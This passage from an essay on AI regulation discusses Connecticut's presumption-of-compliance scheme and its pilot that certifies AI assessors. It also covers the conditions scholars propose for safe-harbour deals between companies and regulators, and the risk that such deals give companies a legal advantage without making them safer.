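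Connecticut has enacted a milder version of Ball's trade. Companies that use AI can apply to the state for approval, and those that take part are presumed to comply with consumer protection and privacy laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). They also get at least 10 days to fix a problem before the state acts. A presumption usually gives up less than immunity does, because the other side can still try to prove a violation.

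Supporters of such deals set conditions. Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance professor quoted by Fathom, wants the government to decide what counts as safe and leave the checking to licensed experts. Ball would limit the protection to the risks that certifiers examine, so a company could not use a cybersecurity certificate to defeat a discrimination claim. Kalkar and colleagues would not let the company choose its evaluator or suppress the findings. Ayres and Braithwaite would want an outsider present when the agency and the company negotiate, though they also think it can be good for an agency to come to care about a company's costs if the agency then stops making pointless demands.

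Reiss (2012) argues that whether a close relationship between an industry and its regulator serves the public is an empirical question. A separate pilot in Connecticut may soon offer some evidence. The state will approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems, and companies whose systems pass can use the result to support their defence in court. If those companies turn out to be no safer than the rest, the state will have given them a legal advantage without getting anything in return.
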